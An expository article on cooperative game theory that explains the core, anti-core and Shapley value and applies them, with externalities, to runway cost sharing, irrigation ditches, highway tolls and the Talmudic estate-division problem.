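# Airport, Claims, Spanning Tree and River Problems as Cooperative Games with Externalities

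## Coalitions, their values and the choices of outsiders

Cooperative game theory studies groups whose members can make binding agreements, and how they divide what they gain or owe together. Four of its standard problems concern airports, claims, spanning trees and rivers. In the airport problem, airlines split the cost of a shared runway, which must be long enough for the largest aircraft even though smaller ones need less. In the claims problem, creditors divide an estate that is too small to pay them all. In the spanning tree problem, users of a network, such as households that want water or electricity, share the cost of the cheapest set of links that connects each of them to a source, directly or through one another. In the river problem, countries along a river all want to use its water, and water consumed upstream does not reach the countries downstream.

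In each case, the argument over fair shares comes down to what a group could have secured without the rest. Two airlines with small aircraft, for example, will point out that a short runway of their own would have cost less than the share they are asked to pay. But what a group can secure alone depends on what the others do. The pair need build nothing if the other airlines have already built a two-kilometre runway. Similarly, creditors who come late get nothing if the others have already emptied the estate.

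### Values, the core and the anti-core

A cooperative game with transferable payments consists of a set of agents, N, and a value v(S) for every coalition S. A coalition is any group of agents that acts together, and its value is the most that its members can jointly gain. The empty coalition has value 0, and N itself is called the grand coalition. "Transferable" means that agents can pay one another in money, one for one, so a single total describes what a coalition has to divide.

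Three bands, A, B and C, can give concerts alone or together. Alone, they make profits of 6, 12 and 18 respectively (in hundreds of euros). A and B together make 30, A and C make 36, B and C make 48, and a festival with all three makes 90. How should they divide the 90?

The core is the set of divisions of the total that give every coalition at least its value. If A gets 60 and B and C get 15 each, B and C together have 30 but could earn 48 on their own, so that division is outside the core. An equal split of 30 each is in the core, since every pair then has 60 and no pair can earn more than 48. In some games the core is empty. In an example from Serrano (2007), *Cooperative Games*, three players vote on a prize of 1, and any two of them can take all of it. A division in the core would have to give every pair at least 1. Adding up the three pairs counts each player twice, so the players would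 need at least 1.5 in total, but the prize is only 1.

The anti-core reverses the inequality and contains the divisions of the total that give every coalition at most its value. For the bands it is empty, because A, B and C could take no more than 6 + 12 + 18 = 36, which leaves 54 of the 90 undivided. The anti-core makes sense when each coalition's value is the most it could have hoped for. Atay and Trudeau (2024) point out in *Optimistic and pessimistic approaches for cooperative games* that a coalition that receives more than this does so at the others' expense, and the others may then withdraw from the agreement.

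Two games v and w are dual when a coalition's value in one is the total minus the outsiders' value in the other. That is, w(S) = v(N) − v(N∖S), where N∖S is the set of agents outside S. The dual value of band A is 90 − 48 = 42, the amount by which the total falls if A leaves; for B and C the dual values are 54 and 60. Since the total is 90, A gets at most 42 exactly when B and C together get at least 48. The same equivalence holds for every coalition, so the anti-core of a game is the core of its dual.

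When the agents divide a cost, the value of a coalition is the least that its members must jointly pay, and the inequalities that define the core and anti-core reverse. A division of costs is in the core if every coalition pays at most its cost, and in the anti-core if every coalition pays at least its cost.

### The Shapley value

The core can hold many divisions or none. The Shapley value always picks exactly one. Imagine the agents entering a room one at a time, each taking the amount by which its arrival raises the value of the group in the room. That amount is the agent's marginal contribution, and it depends on who is already there. The Shapley value is the average over all orders of arrival, with every order equally likely. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".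 The formula for agent i is

Shᵢ(v) = Σ [ s! (n − s − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i, n is the number of agents and s the number of members of S. The second bracket is i's marginal contribution to S. The first is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i: they can line up in s! ways, the agents who come after i in (n − s − 1)! ways, and there are n! orders in all.

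Three bands can arrive in six orders. In the order A, B, C, band A adds 6, B adds 24 by raising the total from 6 to 30, and C adds 60 by raising it from 30 to 90. The other rows follow in the same way.

| Order of arrival | A brings | B brings | C brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 24 | 60 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 54 | 30 |
| B, A, C | 18 | 12 | 60 |
| B, C, A | 42 | 12 | 36 |
| C, A, B | 18 | 54 | 18 |
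| C, B, A | 42 | 30 | 18 |
| Sum | 132 | 186 | 222 |
| Average | 22 | 31 | 37 |

The three averages add up to 90. The formula gives the same 22 for A without the table, as the sum of a third of 6, a sixth of 18 (joining B), a sixth of 18 (joining C) and a third of 42 (joining both).

In 1953, Shapley justified the rule with four requirements. The shares must add up to the total. Agents who contribute the same to every coalition must get equal shares. An agent who contributes nothing to any coalition must get nothing. An agent's share in the sum of two games must equal the sum of its shares in each. Only one rule meets all four. Serrano remarks that almost nothing in these requirements suggests marginal contributions, and that additivity has the least to do with fairness; its purpose is to keep the mathematics simple.

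A division based on average contributions need not be stable. Suppose a seller owns a violin that she has no use for, and each of two buyers would pay 60 for it. Any coalition of the seller and at least one buyer has a value of 60, and every other coalition has a value of 0. A buyer adds value only when he arrives second, right after the seller, which happens in one of the six possible orders. The Shapley value therefore gives 10 to each buyer and 40 to the seller. But the seller and one buyer could trade by themselves and share 60, while this division gives them only 50 together.

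The problem is that the second buyer adds nothing once the first is there. The bands, by contrast, add more when other bands are present. A adds 6 to an empty stage, 18 if one other band is on the bill and 42 if both are. A game is convex when every agent's marginal contribution stays the same or increases as the coalition it joins grows; in the words of RAND's summary of Shapley's *Cores of Convex Games*, the incentives for joining a coalition increase as it grows. The core of a convex game is never empty, and it contains the Shapley value.

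Suppose the agents arrive one at a time and each receives its marginal contribution. A member of a coalition S may arrive after some outsiders as well as after other members of S, and by convexity the outsiders' presence cannot lower its contribution. The members of S together therefore receive at least what they would have received by arriving on their own in the same order, which is exactly v(S). In the order A, B, C, for instance, A and C receive 6 and 60, well above the 36 they could earn as a pair, because C arrives after B. Every order thus gives a division in the core. The Shapley value is the average of these divisions over all orders, and averaging preserves the core inequalities, so the Shapley value is in the core too.

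A game is concave when an agent's marginal contribution never grows as the coalition it joins grows. The same argument with the inequalities reversed shows that the Shapley value of a concave game is in the anti-core. Concavity is the desirable property for cost games, because the Shapley value then charges no coalition more than its own cost.

### Why one number per coalition is not enough

So far we have taken the numbers v(S) as given. This assumes, as Serrano states explicitly, that outsiders cannot prevent a coalition from achieving its payoffs, whatever they do. The assumption is reasonable for three bands that play in different towns. It fails when there are externalities, which are effects of the outsiders' actions on a coalition, positive if they help it and negative if they hurt it. Macho-Stadler, Pérez-Castrillo and Wettstein (2017), in *Extensions of the Shapley value for Environments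 with Externalities*, give the example of treaties, where the signatories' gain depends on whether the other countries form their own union or stay separate. Mergers and cartels raise the same issue.

A market with three identical firms shows how much a coalition's value can depend on how outsiders group themselves. In the model of *Cooperative oligopoly games* (2011), firms sell the same product, each decides how much to produce, and the price falls one for one as total output rises. Suppose the highest price any buyer would pay exceeds the unit cost by 12. When k independent sellers compete, each earns (12/(k + 1))², which is 36 for a monopolist, 16 for each of two sellers and 9 for each of three. The value of firm A alone is therefore 9 if B and C compete with each other and 16 if they merge.

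If every firm expects to earn 9 by leaving alone, the three can form a cartel and split the 36 equally. Each firm gets 12 and any pair gets 24, more than the 16 the pair would earn by leaving, so the division is in the core. If every firm expects to earn 16 by leaving alone, because it expects the other two to stay together, the three demand a total of 48 and the core is empty. The two cases differ only in what the firms assume about the outsiders.

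### A value for every grouping of the outsiders

One remedy is to give a coalition a separate value for every way in which the outsiders may group themselves. Thrall and Lucas (1963) did this in *N‐person games in partition function form*, replacing the single value of a coalition with a partition function. For the three firms, this function has ten entries, with two values for each firm alone (9 and 16), one for each of the three pairs (16), and one for the grand coalition (36).

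Giving a coalition a separate value for each way the outsiders can group themselves is more realistic than giving it a single value. Grabisch (2010), in *The lattice of embedded subsets*, observes that an ordinary value v(S) can be read as the result of a contest between S and a single block of opponents, when the opponents may well split into several groups. The more realistic approach requires a longer list of values. With n agents, a coalition of s members faces n − s outsiders, and the number of ways to sort them into groups is the Bell number, which is 1 for one outsider, 2 for two, 5 for three, 15 for four and 52 for five. With four agents, the four single agents need 5 values each, the six pairs 2 each, the four triples 1 each and the grand coalition 1, which makes 20 + 12 + 4 + 1 = 37. In general, the total is the Bell number for n + 1 minus the Bell number for n. The totals in the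 table's last column come from *Number of embedded coalitions in an n-person game*, an entry in OEIS, an online encyclopedia of number sequences.

| Agents | One value per coalition | Partition function |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 10 |
| 4 | 15 | 37 |
| 5 | 31 | 151 |
| 7 | 127 | 3,263 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 562,595 |

A problem with ten airlines or creditors is not large. After all the values are listed, someone still has to choose a rule that turns the several values for each coalition into one share for each agent.

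### Choosing first and choosing last

The other remedy keeps one number per coalition and fixes an assumption about what outsiders do. Much of the work on networks, rivers and queues does this, with a separate version for each problem. In the journal version of their paper, Atay and Trudeau (2026) put these versions into one framework, in which outsiders may change what a coalition can do but not what it gains from a given action.

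In the first game, the coalition chooses before the outsiders. It picks the best option available while the outsiders are inactive, and its value is what it gains. In the last game, the outsiders choose first, as one group, and take what is best for themselves. The coalition then does as well as it can with the options that remain. When several choices are equally good for the outsiders but not for the coalition, the last game has two versions, one with the choice that is best for the coalition and one with the choice that is worst for it.

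Three friends arrive at a cinema with three seats left, worth 10, 6 and 4 euros more than the ticket price to whoever sits in them. A friend gains 10 by choosing first and 4 by choosing last, and a pair gains 16 by choosing first and 10 by choosing last. The externality is negative because each seat an outsider takes leaves the coalition fewer to choose from. The optimistic game assumes that a coalition chooses first, which gives it the highest value, and the pessimistic game assumes that it chooses last. The two games are also dual here. The seats are worth 20 in total, and subtracting the 16 that a pair gains by choosing first leaves the 4 that the third friend gains by choosing last.

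By contrast, the externality is positive when three households share a snow-covered lane that takes an hour to clear. A household that moves first shovels for the full hour, while one that moves after the others finds the lane already clear. Because the outsiders' work helps a household that moves later, the last game is optimistic and the first game is pessimistic.

| Externality | Choosing first | Choosing last | Standard problems |
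|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | optimistic | pessimistic | estate, river |
| Positive | pessimistic | optimistic | runway, network |

The assumption that outsiders act in their own interest matters most for the pessimistic values. An older definition, the alpha game, instead assumes that outsiders do whatever hurts the coalition most. In the cinema example, two of the friends could buy the third ticket as well and leave the seat empty, which would cut the last friend's value from 4 to 0. The two would be paying for an unused seat, and Atay and Trudeau exclude such threats because outsiders would have no reason to carry them out.

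The pessimistic values are lower bounds on what coalitions should receive and the optimistic values are upper bounds, so the core is used with the pessimistic game and the anti-core with the optimistic one. With negative externalities, choosing first is the best case for a coalition and choosing last is the worst, even if its members can move at different times. With positive externalities, choosing first is the worst case even when members can move at different times, but Atay and Trudeau found that choosing last is not always the best. A coalition can sometimes gain more if a few of its members move early at a loss, because this leads the outsiders to do more, which benefits the members who waited.

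## Paying for a runway

Littlechild and Owen (1973) studied the airport problem in *A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case*. A runway long enough for one aircraft also serves every smaller one at no extra cost, so the airport needs only the longest runway that any airline requires.

Suppose airlines 1, 2 and 3 have one aircraft each and need runways that would cost €6 million, €10 million and €18 million, respectively. Airline 3's runway can serve all three, so the total cost is €18 million instead of €34 million for separate runways. All three airlines use the near segment of this runway, which costs €6 million. Airlines 2 and 3 use the middle segment, which costs €4 million, and only airline 3 needs the far segment, which costs €8 million.

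The problem arises wherever users need different amounts of the same thing. *Cost allocation and airport problems* (Thomson, 2014) gives the example of ranchers along an irrigation ditch, each of whom needs the ditch only from the headgate to his own ranch. It also describes firms that start using a building's security service on the same day and stop at different times.

### Building first and building last

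A coalition that builds first pays for the longest runway that any of its members needs, which costs 10 for airlines 1 and 2 together and 18 for any coalition that includes airline 3. A coalition that builds last pays only for the extension it needs beyond the outsiders' runway. Airlines 1 and 2 then pay nothing, because airline 3 has already built the whole runway, and airline 3 pays 8 to extend the runway on which the others have spent 10.

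| Coalition | Cost if it builds first | Cost if it builds last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 18 | 8 |
| 1 and 2 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 18 | 8 |
| 2 and 3 | 18 | 12 |
| All three | 18 | 18 |

The externality is positive because a coalition can use whatever the outsiders have built and never has to build more for them. Airline 1's cost is 6 in the pessimistic first game but 0 in the optimistic last game.

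The two games are nevertheless dual. A coalition that builds last pays 18 minus what the outsiders pay when they build first, so airlines 2 and 3 pay 18 − 6 = 12. This holds because the final runway is the same, and costs 18, whoever builds first. Atay and Trudeau attribute this to the airlines' fixed needs. Each airline requires a certain length whatever it has to pay, so a coalition and its outsiders still produce the efficient runway when they build in turn and consider only their own aircraft. This is the general condition for duality in the paper's framework.

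### Which divisions are in the core

Thomson calls the core conditions of the first game the no-subsidy constraints, since a group that pays more than its own runway would cost subsidises everyone else. Most of them are redundant if no airline pays less than zero. It is then enough that airline 1 pays at most 6, that airlines 1 and 2 together pay at most 10, and that all three pay 18. The condition that airlines 1 and 3 together pay at most 18, for example, follows from the total being 18 and airline 2 paying at least zero. In general, n airlines require n conditions instead of 2ⁿ − 1, so ten airlines require 10 instead of 1,023.

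Under these conditions, airline 1 can pay anything from 0 to 6, airline 2 anything from 0 to 10, and airline 3 anything from 8 to 18. The core is the four-sided region with corners (6, 4, 8), (6, 0, 12), (0, 10, 8) and (0, 0, 18), where each triple lists the payments by airlines 1, 2 and 3.

Since the games are dual, the anti-core of the last game is the same region. Airlines 2 and 3 would pay 12 if they built last, so together they must pay at least 12. That leaves at most 6 for airline 1, the same limit as in the first game. Whether outsiders would build before or after a coalition therefore does not change which divisions are acceptable.

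### An equal share of every segment

One simple rule splits the cost of each segment equally among the airlines that use it. The near segment costs each of the three airlines 2. The middle segment costs airlines 2 and 3 another 2 each, and airline 3 pays the 8 for the far segment alone. The division is (2, 4, 12). With n airlines whose runways cost c₁ ≤ c₂ ≤ … ≤ cₙ, airline i pays

xᵢ = c₁/n + (c₂ − c₁)/(n − 1) + … + (cᵢ − cᵢ₋₁)/(n − i + 1)

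Thomson calls this the sequential equal contributions rule and notes that people often propose it spontaneously when they first hear of the problem. The consultants Baker and Associates discussed it in a 1965 report on runway costs, written for an association of American airlines. Littlechild and Owen found that this existing rule for landing charges gives the Shapley value of the first game.

The table lists the three airlines' marginal contributions to the cost in each order of arrival.

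| Order of arrival | First game | Last game |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | (6, 4, 8) | (0, 0, 18) |
| 1, 3, 2 | (6, 0, 12) | (0, 10, 8) |
| 2, 1, 3 | (0, 10, 8) | (0, 0, 18) |
| 2, 3, 1 | (0, 10, 8) | (6, 0, 12) |
| 3, 1, 2 | (0, 0, 18) | (0, 10, 8) |
| 3, 2, 1 | (0, 0, 18) | (6, 4, 8) |
| Average | (2, 4, 12) | (2, 4, 12) |

In the first game, a group's cost includes a segment if at least one airline in the group uses it. The first user to arrive therefore pays for the whole segment. Each user is equally likely to arrive first, so on average each pays an equal share.

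In the last game, a group pays for a segment only if every airline that uses the segment is in the group, since otherwise an outsider has already built it. The last user to arrive therefore pays the segment's whole cost, and each user is equally likely to be last. Each order of arrival gives the same payments in the last game as the reverse order gives in the first game, so the average payments in the two games are equal. This is true of any pair of dual games.

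Márkus, Pintér and Radványi (2026), in *The Shapley value for airport and irrigation games*, state the segment argument in general form. They write the airport game as a sum of simple games, one for each segment, in which a coalition pays the segment's cost if it contains at least one user of the segment and nothing otherwise. Shapley's requirements then determine how to divide each cost. Users of a segment are interchangeable, so they pay equal shares, and airlines that do not use it pay nothing. By additivity, each airline's total charge is the sum of its shares across the segments.

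The first game is also concave, because a group needs at least as much runway as any smaller group within it, so another airline adds no more to its cost. The Shapley value is therefore in the core. For example, airlines 1 and 2 together pay 6, less than the 10 that their own runway would cost.

### Rival rules

Several other rules also give divisions in the core. Thomson's survey covers all the rules below, which are applied here to the runways that cost 6, 10 and 18.

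| Rule | Airline 1 | Airline 2 | Airline 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal share of every segment | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Each pays only for the length that smaller aircraft do not need | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Equal payments, as far as the core allows | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Payments in proportion to the cost of one's own runway | 3.2 | 5.3 | 9.5 |
| Equal savings compared with building alone | 0.7 | 4.7 | 12.7 |
| Nucleolus | 3 | 3.5 | 11.5 |

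The nucleolus is the division that stays as far as possible from violating any of the core's conditions. Under it, airline 1 pays 3 less than its own runway would cost, and airlines 1 and 2 together pay 3.5 less than a runway for both would cost.

One argument for the equal split of segments over the other rules is a theorem in Thomson's survey that derives it from two conditions. Airlines with equal needs should pay equal amounts, and an airline's payment should not depend on the costs of airlines that need at least as much as it does. To see why these conditions lead to the equal split in the example, suppose first that airlines 2 and 3 needed only the short runway. Airline 1's payment would not change, and three equal airlines would share a cost of 6, so airline 1 pays 2. Now suppose that only airline 3's needs changed, and it needed just the medium runway, which costs 10. Airline 2's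 payment would not change. Airline 1 would still pay 2, and airlines 2 and 3 would split the other 8 equally, so airline 2 pays 4. Airline 3 pays the remaining 12.

Dubey (1982) had already shown, in *The Shapley Value as Aircraft Landing Fees–Revisited*, that the Shapley value is the only rule for runway charges that satisfies a list of natural properties.

The independence condition is the main point of dispute. The rule of equal payments violates it, because airline 1 pays 5 under that rule but would pay only 4 if airline 2's runway cost 8 instead of 10. Someone who believes that small users should be unaffected by the needs of large ones will accept the condition, and the equal split of segments follows, while someone who cares more about equal payments will reject it. The other condition is also open to dispute. Thomson points out that ranchers at the same distance from the headgate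 may irrigate unequal areas, which may be a good reason to charge them differently.

### The temptation to wait

Under the equal split of segments, the airlines pay 2, 4 and 12. If each could wait until the other two had built, they would pay 0, 0 and 8, so all three would rather build last. Those payments cover only 8 of the total cost of 18, so the core of the last game is empty. However the cost is divided, at least one airline will wish it had waited. A division in the core of the first game only ensures that nobody gains by building a separate runway.

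In *Coalition formation in the Airport Problem*, Farrokhi (2009) studied which coalitions form when agents choose freely and the Shapley value divides the cost. He found that neither the grand coalition nor any other large one forms. A few agents build the runway and the others only use it. He identified a coalition of two that forms and examined whether it is stable.

In the example, this can happen if the builders pay for the longest runway any of them needs and split its cost segment by segment, while outsiders use it for free and pay for any extension of their own.

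| Builders | Airline 1 pays | Airline 2 pays | Airline 3 pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 5 | 13 |
| 1 and 3 | 3 | 0 | 15 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 7 | 8 |

Each airline pays least when it alone stays out. If two must build, airlines 2 and 3 will choose each other, because either would pay 2 more with airline 1 as its partner. Each would pay 1 less if airline 1 joined them, but airline 1 would then pay 2 instead of nothing.

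Whether this pair stays together depends on what each member expects to happen if it leaves. If airline 3 would go on to build the whole runway alone, airline 2 can leave too and pay nothing. But if using the airport is worth 5 to airline 1, 6 to airline 2 and 14 to airline 3, no airline would build alone. Neither airline 2 nor airline 3 would build with airline 1 either, since airline 2 would have to pay 7 and airline 3 would have to pay 15. Airlines 2 and 3 each gain 1 by staying together and get nothing if they separate, so the pair is stable. Airline 1 gains 5 without paying. The pair could threaten to build nothing unless airline 1 contributes, but it would lose its own gain by doing so, so the threat is hardly credible.

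The airport problem includes only costs, not these values. Littlechild and Owen added the airlines' profits in a later paper, and any prediction about who will build needs profits or something similar.

The free ride also requires that nobody can keep outsiders off the runway. This is plausible for a ditch or a road without tolls, but much less so for an airport, where every landing can carry a fee. Airlines 2 and 3 would then charge airline 1 to land, and airline 1 would gain little or nothing by waiting.

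Better foresight does not necessarily lead to full cooperation. In *Coalitional Power and Public Goods*, Ray and Vohra (2001) let agents write binding agreements and assumed that each coalition correctly predicts how all the others will group themselves. Full cooperation, and with it an efficient supply of the public good, resulted only in some cases. This matters less for a runway with fixed needs, because its final length is the same whoever builds it, and the coalitions determine only who pays. But the coalitions can also affect the length if an airline would give up its large aircraft when the bill gets too high.

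The rules of negotiation can also remove the problem. Thomson cites a procedure designed by Chun, Hu and Yeh, with a fixed sequence of moves, that leads self-interested agents to the equal split of segments.

### Landing fees in Birmingham and a ditch in Montana

Littlechild and Thompson (1977), in *Aircraft Landing Fees*, applied these ideas to Birmingham Airport in England, using figures for 1968 and 1969. Debate about airport pricing had centred on congestion, which they considered negligible at most airports. They proposed that aircraft types share the cost of the runway like members of a club. They used linear programming to find the best runway size, and derived rules of thumb for fees from the Shapley value and the nucleolus. As far as they knew, it was the largest numerical application of game theory at the time.

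*Birmingham Airport data* (2025) covers 13,572 take-offs and landings by 11 types of aircraft. If each take-off or landing is an agent, the number of coalitions has 4,086 digits, so they can't all be listed to calculate a Shapley value. Splitting each segment equally takes only 11 divisions, one for each type of aircraft.

Treating movements as agents also changes how much each airline pays. Suppose airlines 1, 2 and 3 land 60, 30 and 10 times a year, and the runway's near, middle and far segments cost 6,000, 4,000 and 8,000 euros a year.

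| | Landings | Fee per landing | Total | Total if each airline is one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline 1 | 60 | 60 | 3,600 | 2,000 |
| Airline 2 | 30 | 160 | 4,800 | 4,000 |
| Airline 3 | 10 | 960 | 9,600 | 12,000 |

All 100 landings use the near segment, which adds 60 euros to the cost of each. The 40 landings by airlines 2 and 3 cost another 100 each for the middle segment, and airline 3's ten landings cost another 800 each for the far one. Airline 1 pays 1,600 more than it would if each airline counted as one agent, because it uses the runway most often. Both columns use the same rule, and the Shapley value does not determine whether to count airlines or landings.

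Bernárdez Ferradás, Sánchez Rodríguez and Mirás Calvo (2025) released software for calculating such divisions, which includes the Birmingham records. The worked example with the data splits the runway's capital cost among all movements, then adds each aircraft type's own maintenance cost per movement.

Some users of irrigation ditches have adopted the rule themselves. Aadland and Kolpin (1998) studied a ditch in south-central Montana where the ranchers share the cost of each section among those who need it, so a rancher near the headgate pays nothing towards the sections below his land. Citing them, Thomson reports that this is a standard way to divide the cost of irrigation ditches.

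Not every ditch uses it. In 2004, Aadland and Kolpin published a survey of ranchers on a large number of Montana ditches, looking for environmental conditions that could predict the choice of rule. They found that the rules differed mainly in whether a rancher's payment depends on the costs of those further downstream. This is the independence condition again, and theory does not force the choice.

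### Ditches that branch

Unlike a runway, which is a single line, a ditch can fork. Márkus and colleagues treat the general case, in which the sections form a tree rooted at the headgate, with each user at a node and exactly one path from the headgate to each user. In one of their examples, a section costing 12 leads from the headgate to user 1. On another branch, a section costing 5 leads from the headgate to user 2, and a section costing 8 continues to user 3. The whole ditch costs 25.

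The equal split works as before, since it depends only on who uses each section. User 1 pays 12, user 2 pays 2.5 and user 3 pays 2.5 + 8 = 10.5. This division is the Shapley value, and it is in the core because the game is still concave. But the users now have different incentives to wait. User 2 would pay nothing if user 3 built first, and user 3 would pay only 8 if user 2 built first. User 1 pays 12 in any case, because the others' sections are of no use to it.

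Márkus and colleagues also proved that the Shapley value is the only rule on these trees that meets Shapley's requirements, and the only one that meets an alternative set Young proposed in 1985. This needed separate proof because requirements that single out one rule among all games may allow several within a smaller class. Additivity, for instance, concerns sums of games, and the sum of two ditch games need not be a ditch game. Two users who cost 2 each on their own and 3 together do not fit any of these trees, because together they would cost 2 on a single line and 4 on separate branches.

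On a motorway, drivers may use any set of sections, even ones that do not connect, and splitting the cost of each section equally among the trips that use it still gives the Shapley value. *Cost allocation problems on highways with grouped users* (Gómez-Rodríguez, Davila-Pena and Casas-Méndez, 2023) applies this to traffic on the AP-9 in Spain. Heavy lorries need stronger bridges and road surfaces than cars, so the paper divides each section into three levels of strength, which correspond to the segments of a runway. The resulting tolls matched the actual ones for all three classes of vehicle on every section examined, though the operator may have set its tolls in another way.

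They also let groups such as truck drivers and frequent travellers negotiate as blocks, which generally lowered their members' tolls. Thomson reports a similar result for runways, where airlines gain by merging when the cost is divided first among airlines and then among each airline's aircraft.

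## Dividing an estate among creditors

In a claims problem, or bankruptcy problem, a bankrupt debtor's estate E is smaller than the sum of the claims c₁, …, cₙ of his n creditors. A solution divides E among the creditors, giving each an award between zero and her claim. The model also covers rationed medicine, where the patients' needs are the claims, and income tax, where the estate is the total income that taxpayers may keep.

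The most famous case comes from the Babylonian Talmud, a foundation of Jewish law about 2,000 years old. A man dies owing 100, 200 and 300 to creditors 1, 2 and 3. The Mishna, the basic text that the Talmud discusses, states what each creditor receives for three sizes of estate.

| Estate | Creditor 1 | Creditor 2 | Creditor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 200 | 50 | 75 | 75 |
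| 300 | 50 | 100 | 150 |

The creditors share an estate of 100 equally and an estate of 300 in proportion to their claims, but the division of an estate of 200 follows neither rule. Aumann and Maschler (1985), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of a Bankruptcy Problem from the Talmud*, report that many authorities rejected the passage outright and that one modern scholar suspected copying errors.

### Arriving first and arriving last

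Modern work on the problem began with O'Neill's *A Problem of Rights Arbitration from the Talmud* (1980; journal version 1982), which turned each claims problem into a cooperative game. Suppose a bank holds the estate and the creditors run there to withdraw their claims. Let c(S) be the total claims of a coalition S. If S arrives first, it takes the smaller of the estate and c(S). If it arrives last, it takes whatever the other creditors leave, which may be nothing.

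First game: min{E, c(S)}

Last game: max{0, E − c(N∖S)}

| Coalition | Estate 200, first | Estate 200, last | Estate 300, first | Estate 300, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 200 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| 3 | 200 | 0 | 300 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 200 | 0 | 300 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 200 | 0 | 300 | 100 |
| 2 and 3 | 200 | 100 | 300 | 200 |
| All three | 200 | 200 | 300 | 300 |

The externality is negative because outsiders can only reduce what is left of the estate for the coalition. The first game, in which the coalition collects before the outsiders, is therefore optimistic, and the last game, in which it collects after them, is pessimistic. This is the reverse of the airport problem. Aumann and Maschler interpret the pessimistic value as what a coalition can get without going to court, by conceding the outsiders' claims in full and keeping whatever remains.

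The two games are dual. If creditor 1 arrives first, she takes 100 from an estate of 300, which leaves 200 for creditors 2 and 3, who arrive last. As with the runway, the order of arrival changes the shares but not the total. The claims exceed the estate, so the bank always pays out all of it.

The core of the last game contains every division that gives each creditor at least zero and at most her claim. Under such a division, the creditors outside a coalition S receive at most c(N∖S), so S receives at least E − c(N∖S), and it never receives less than zero. These are all the core conditions. Conversely, no division in the core gives a creditor more than her claim, because the others would then receive less than their value. Every solution to a claims problem is therefore in the core, so choosing between them requires some further principle.

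In the first game, however, the core is empty. With an estate of 200, the three creditors could hope for 100, 200 and 200 by arriving first, which adds up to 500, more than the estate. Creditors gain by getting to the bank before the others, unlike airlines, which gain by letting others build first.

### The run-to-the-bank rule

If no creditor has a better right to be paid first, one solution that seems fair is to average each creditor's payments over all orders of arrival. Atay and Trudeau credit O'Neill with this run-to-the-bank rule.

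| Order of arrival | Payments from an estate of 200 | Payments from an estate of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | (100, 100, 0) | (100, 200, 0) |
| 1, 3, 2 | (100, 0, 100) | (100, 0, 200) |
| 2, 1, 3 | (0, 200, 0) | (100, 200, 0) |
| 2, 3, 1 | (0, 200, 0) | (0, 200, 100) |
| 3, 1, 2 | (0, 0, 200) | (0, 0, 300) |
| 3, 2, 1 | (0, 0, 200) | (0, 0, 300) |
| Average | (33.3, 83.3, 83.3) | (50, 100, 150) |

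Each payment is the creditor's marginal contribution in the first game, so the average payment is the Shapley value of that game. The last game has the same Shapley value because it is the dual of the first.

With an estate of 200, the first game is also a runway game, because any coalition takes its largest claim, up to 200, just as any coalition of airlines pays for its longest runway. The corresponding runways cost 100, 200 and 200. Splitting each segment equally among its users gives 33.3 to each creditor for the first 100 and another 50 each to creditors 2 and 3 for the second 100. This is the run-to-the-bank division.

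Rabbi Abraham ben David (Rabad, 1125–1198) divided estates in this way, some eight centuries before consultants discussed the rule for landing fees. Aumann and Maschler add that he used the same method for failed auctions. Suppose three people bid 6, 10 and 18, all of them withdraw, and the seller finds no other buyer. They split the seller's loss of 18 as the three airlines split the cost of the runway, and pay 2, 4 and 12.

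For an estate of 300, the run to the bank no longer agrees with Rabad's method, which gives (33.3, 83.3, 183.3) because only creditor 3 has a claim on the last 100. But creditors 1 and 2 can take all 300 if they arrive together, so the game is no longer a runway game.

### The contested garment

The run to the bank matches the Mishna's awards for estates of 100 and 300, but not for 200. Aumann and Maschler explained all three with another passage of the Mishna, in which two people hold a garment, one claiming all of it and the other half. The first gets three quarters and the second gets one quarter. The person who claims half concedes the other half, and they split the disputed half equally.

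Two creditors can divide any estate on this principle. Creditor 1 concedes whatever exceeds her own claim, which is max{0, E − c₁}, and creditor 2 likewise concedes max{0, E − c₂}. They split the rest equally, so creditor 1 receives

x₁ = max{0, E − c₂} + ½ [E − max{0, E − c₁} − max{0, E − c₂}]

For two creditors, the garment principle gives the same division as a run to the bank, in which each creditor receives the average of what she would get by arriving first and by arriving last. Malkevitch (2005) notes in *Resolving Bankruptcy Claims* that the Shapley value and the garment principle always coincide in this case.

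The rules give different divisions when there are more than two creditors. Aumann and Maschler call a division consistent if every two creditors split the sum of their awards according to the garment principle. Under the Mishna's division of 200, creditors 1 and 2 together get 50 + 75 = 125. Creditor 1 claims only 100 of this, so concedes 25 to creditor 2, and they split the other 100 equally, which gives 50 and 75. Creditors 1 and 3 split their 125 the same way. Creditors 2 and 3 together get 150, and since both claim all of it, each gets 75.

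The run-to-the-bank division fails this test. It gives 33.3 to creditor 1 and 83.3 to creditor 2, but the garment principle would divide their combined 116.7 into 50 and 66.7.

Aumann and Maschler proved that every claims problem has exactly one consistent division, and the rule that selects it is now called the Talmud rule. As the estate grows from zero, the three creditors share every addition equally until creditor 1 has 50, half her claim, which happens at an estate of 150. Creditors 2 and 3 then share the additions until creditor 2 also has half her claim, at 250. Creditor 3 alone receives the next 100. From 350, creditors 2 and 3 share again, and from 450 all three do. Up to half of the total claims, the rule makes the awards as equal as it can without giving anyone more than half her claim. Beyond that point, it equalises losses in the same way.

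Dozens of discussions elsewhere in the Talmud support this turning point by relying on the principle that "more than half is like the whole". The link to the garment is more disputable. The two people's claims to the garment cannot both be valid, whereas the creditors' claims all are, and some authorities concluded that the garment case had no bearing on bankruptcy.

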